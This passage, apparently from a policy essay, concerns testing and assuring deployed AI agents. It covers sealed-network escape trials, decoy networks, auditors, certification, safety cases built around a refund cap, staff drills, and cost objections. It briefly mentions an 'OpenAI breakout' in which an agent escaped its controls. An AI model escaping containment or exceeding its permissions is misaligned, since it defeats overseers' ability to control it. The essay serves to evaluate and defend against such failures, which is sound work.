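The trial would use a simulated company with no route to real systems. Some runs would take place in a sealed network with hidden weaknesses that an agent could combine to escape. In others, researchers would tell the agent in its instructions that it was offline but leave a decoy network reachable, and the right response would be to stop and tell someone. Researchers would start with ordinary controls and add the layers one at a time, measuring unauthorised actions, detection time, false stops and task success.

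If ordinary controls worked equally well at lower cost, that would be evidence against the extra layers. If the signed lists were often bypassed, or if there were more false alarms than staff could handle, the layer concerned would need to be revised or dropped. The prediction about giving up seems the most urgent to test, because impossible tasks contributed to the OpenAI breakout and a "cannot be done" option is easy to add.

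### No published trial of the full set

No published trial seems to have tested a commercial agent against requirements like the three above. The closest work is a joint exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Such tests measure how often an agent misbehaves, but not how much damage it can do before someone stops it or whether a victim could find out whose agent it was.

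In an earlier Singapore pilot, outside firms tested generative AI applications in real use. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants afterwards wanted industry standards on what to test and how, and a scheme for accrediting testers, which now exists.

### Who checks

A company that assesses itself knows the system best and can test every week, but it also chooses which faults to plant. Even so, the EU relies on self-assessment for most uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment.

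An independent auditor can choose which faults to test and when. Chee reports that Singapore accredited its first five testing firms in October, after evaluating their competence, track record and finances. A shop can learn from this accreditation that a tester is competent, but not whether an agent has passed a test. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because the client normally pays them. A regulator or insurer that relies on the result should therefore sometimes repeat a few tests itself.

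A certification body compares the system with a published standard and issues a certificate. This requires an agreed standard with pass marks, but Al-Refai and colleagues found no standardised way to evaluate whether agents can be trusted in critical systems. They recommend grades like those in aviation and carmaking, which require stricter evidence when a failure would do more harm. A refund agent might need only the tests above, while an agent that controls part of a power grid would need much more.

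Tests can't cover every situation, so engineers in high-risk industries also write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the shop, the top claim might be that no fault can cost more than £1,200 an hour. It would rest on smaller claims:

- The payment service refuses the 21st refund in any 60 minutes.
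- All copies of the agent share one allowance.
- Only the manager can raise the cap.
- The agent has no other way to give money away.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and an assessor can challenge each one separately. The last claim is the most likely to fail, for instance because the agent can also issue vouchers. Farrell and colleagues describe a safety case for drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS. It uses evidence from laboratory experiments and a simulated mine to support the claim that a drone that loses its signal will retrace its path and land safely. The people who write a safety case look for evidence in its favour, so it can still persuade readers of something false. Someone else should be responsible for trying to refute it.

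Drills test the people involved, and one could have safely exposed the weakness in how OpenAI's staff handled the June alert. In the shop's drill, an alert might go off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the assessor would record who answered, how long they took to halt the agent and whether anyone saved the logs before restarting it. Raftari also suggests mixing prohibited requests with genuine ones to see how many the human reviewers reject. If a clerk approves 15 of 20 prohibited requests, the shop shouldn't count that clerk as a safeguard.

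### Objections

The common complaint that standards take years to write while agents change in months is a strong objection to rules that require a particular filter or training method, but a much weaker one to rules about outcomes. A limit such as "no fault may cost more than £1,200" will make as much sense for next year's model as for this one. Outcome rules don't specify what a small shop should do to comply, but guidance can, and IMDA's four-month update suggests that guidance can keep up fairly well with changes in agents.

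Critics also worry that companies will write rules that suit themselves. More than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on Singapore's kit, and NIST's initiative is openly industry-led. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop the AI Act's standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Excluding companies would leave out most of the people who know how agents fail. It would be better to let companies help design the tests, to publish who took part and what they proposed, and to have a public authority set the pass marks, because a self-serving choice there would do the most damage.

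The most serious technical objection is that a system that passes a test may fail it after a model update. If an audit takes three weeks and the vendor updates the model every two, the auditor's report will be out of date by the time it is finished. The shop can handle much of this by running the automatic loss tests after every update and saving full audits for changes to tools, permissions or caps. It should also repeat the tests on a schedule, because a developer may change a hosted model without telling anyone. Results that depend on the model's judgement apply only to the version tested, but a cap in the payment service should work the same way whichever model makes the request, which is another reason to put the limit there.

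Cost is small deployers' hardest objection to answer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A shop whose cap prevents about £1,440 of expected loss a year can't justify spending that much to test it. But if 1,000 shops use the same refund software, the vendor could pay for a €40,000 assessment and recover €40 from each. Each shop would then test only what it controls, such as its cap, contact details and log storage, which might take an afternoon. The shared assessment must be thorough, because any fault it misses will be present in all 1,000 shops.
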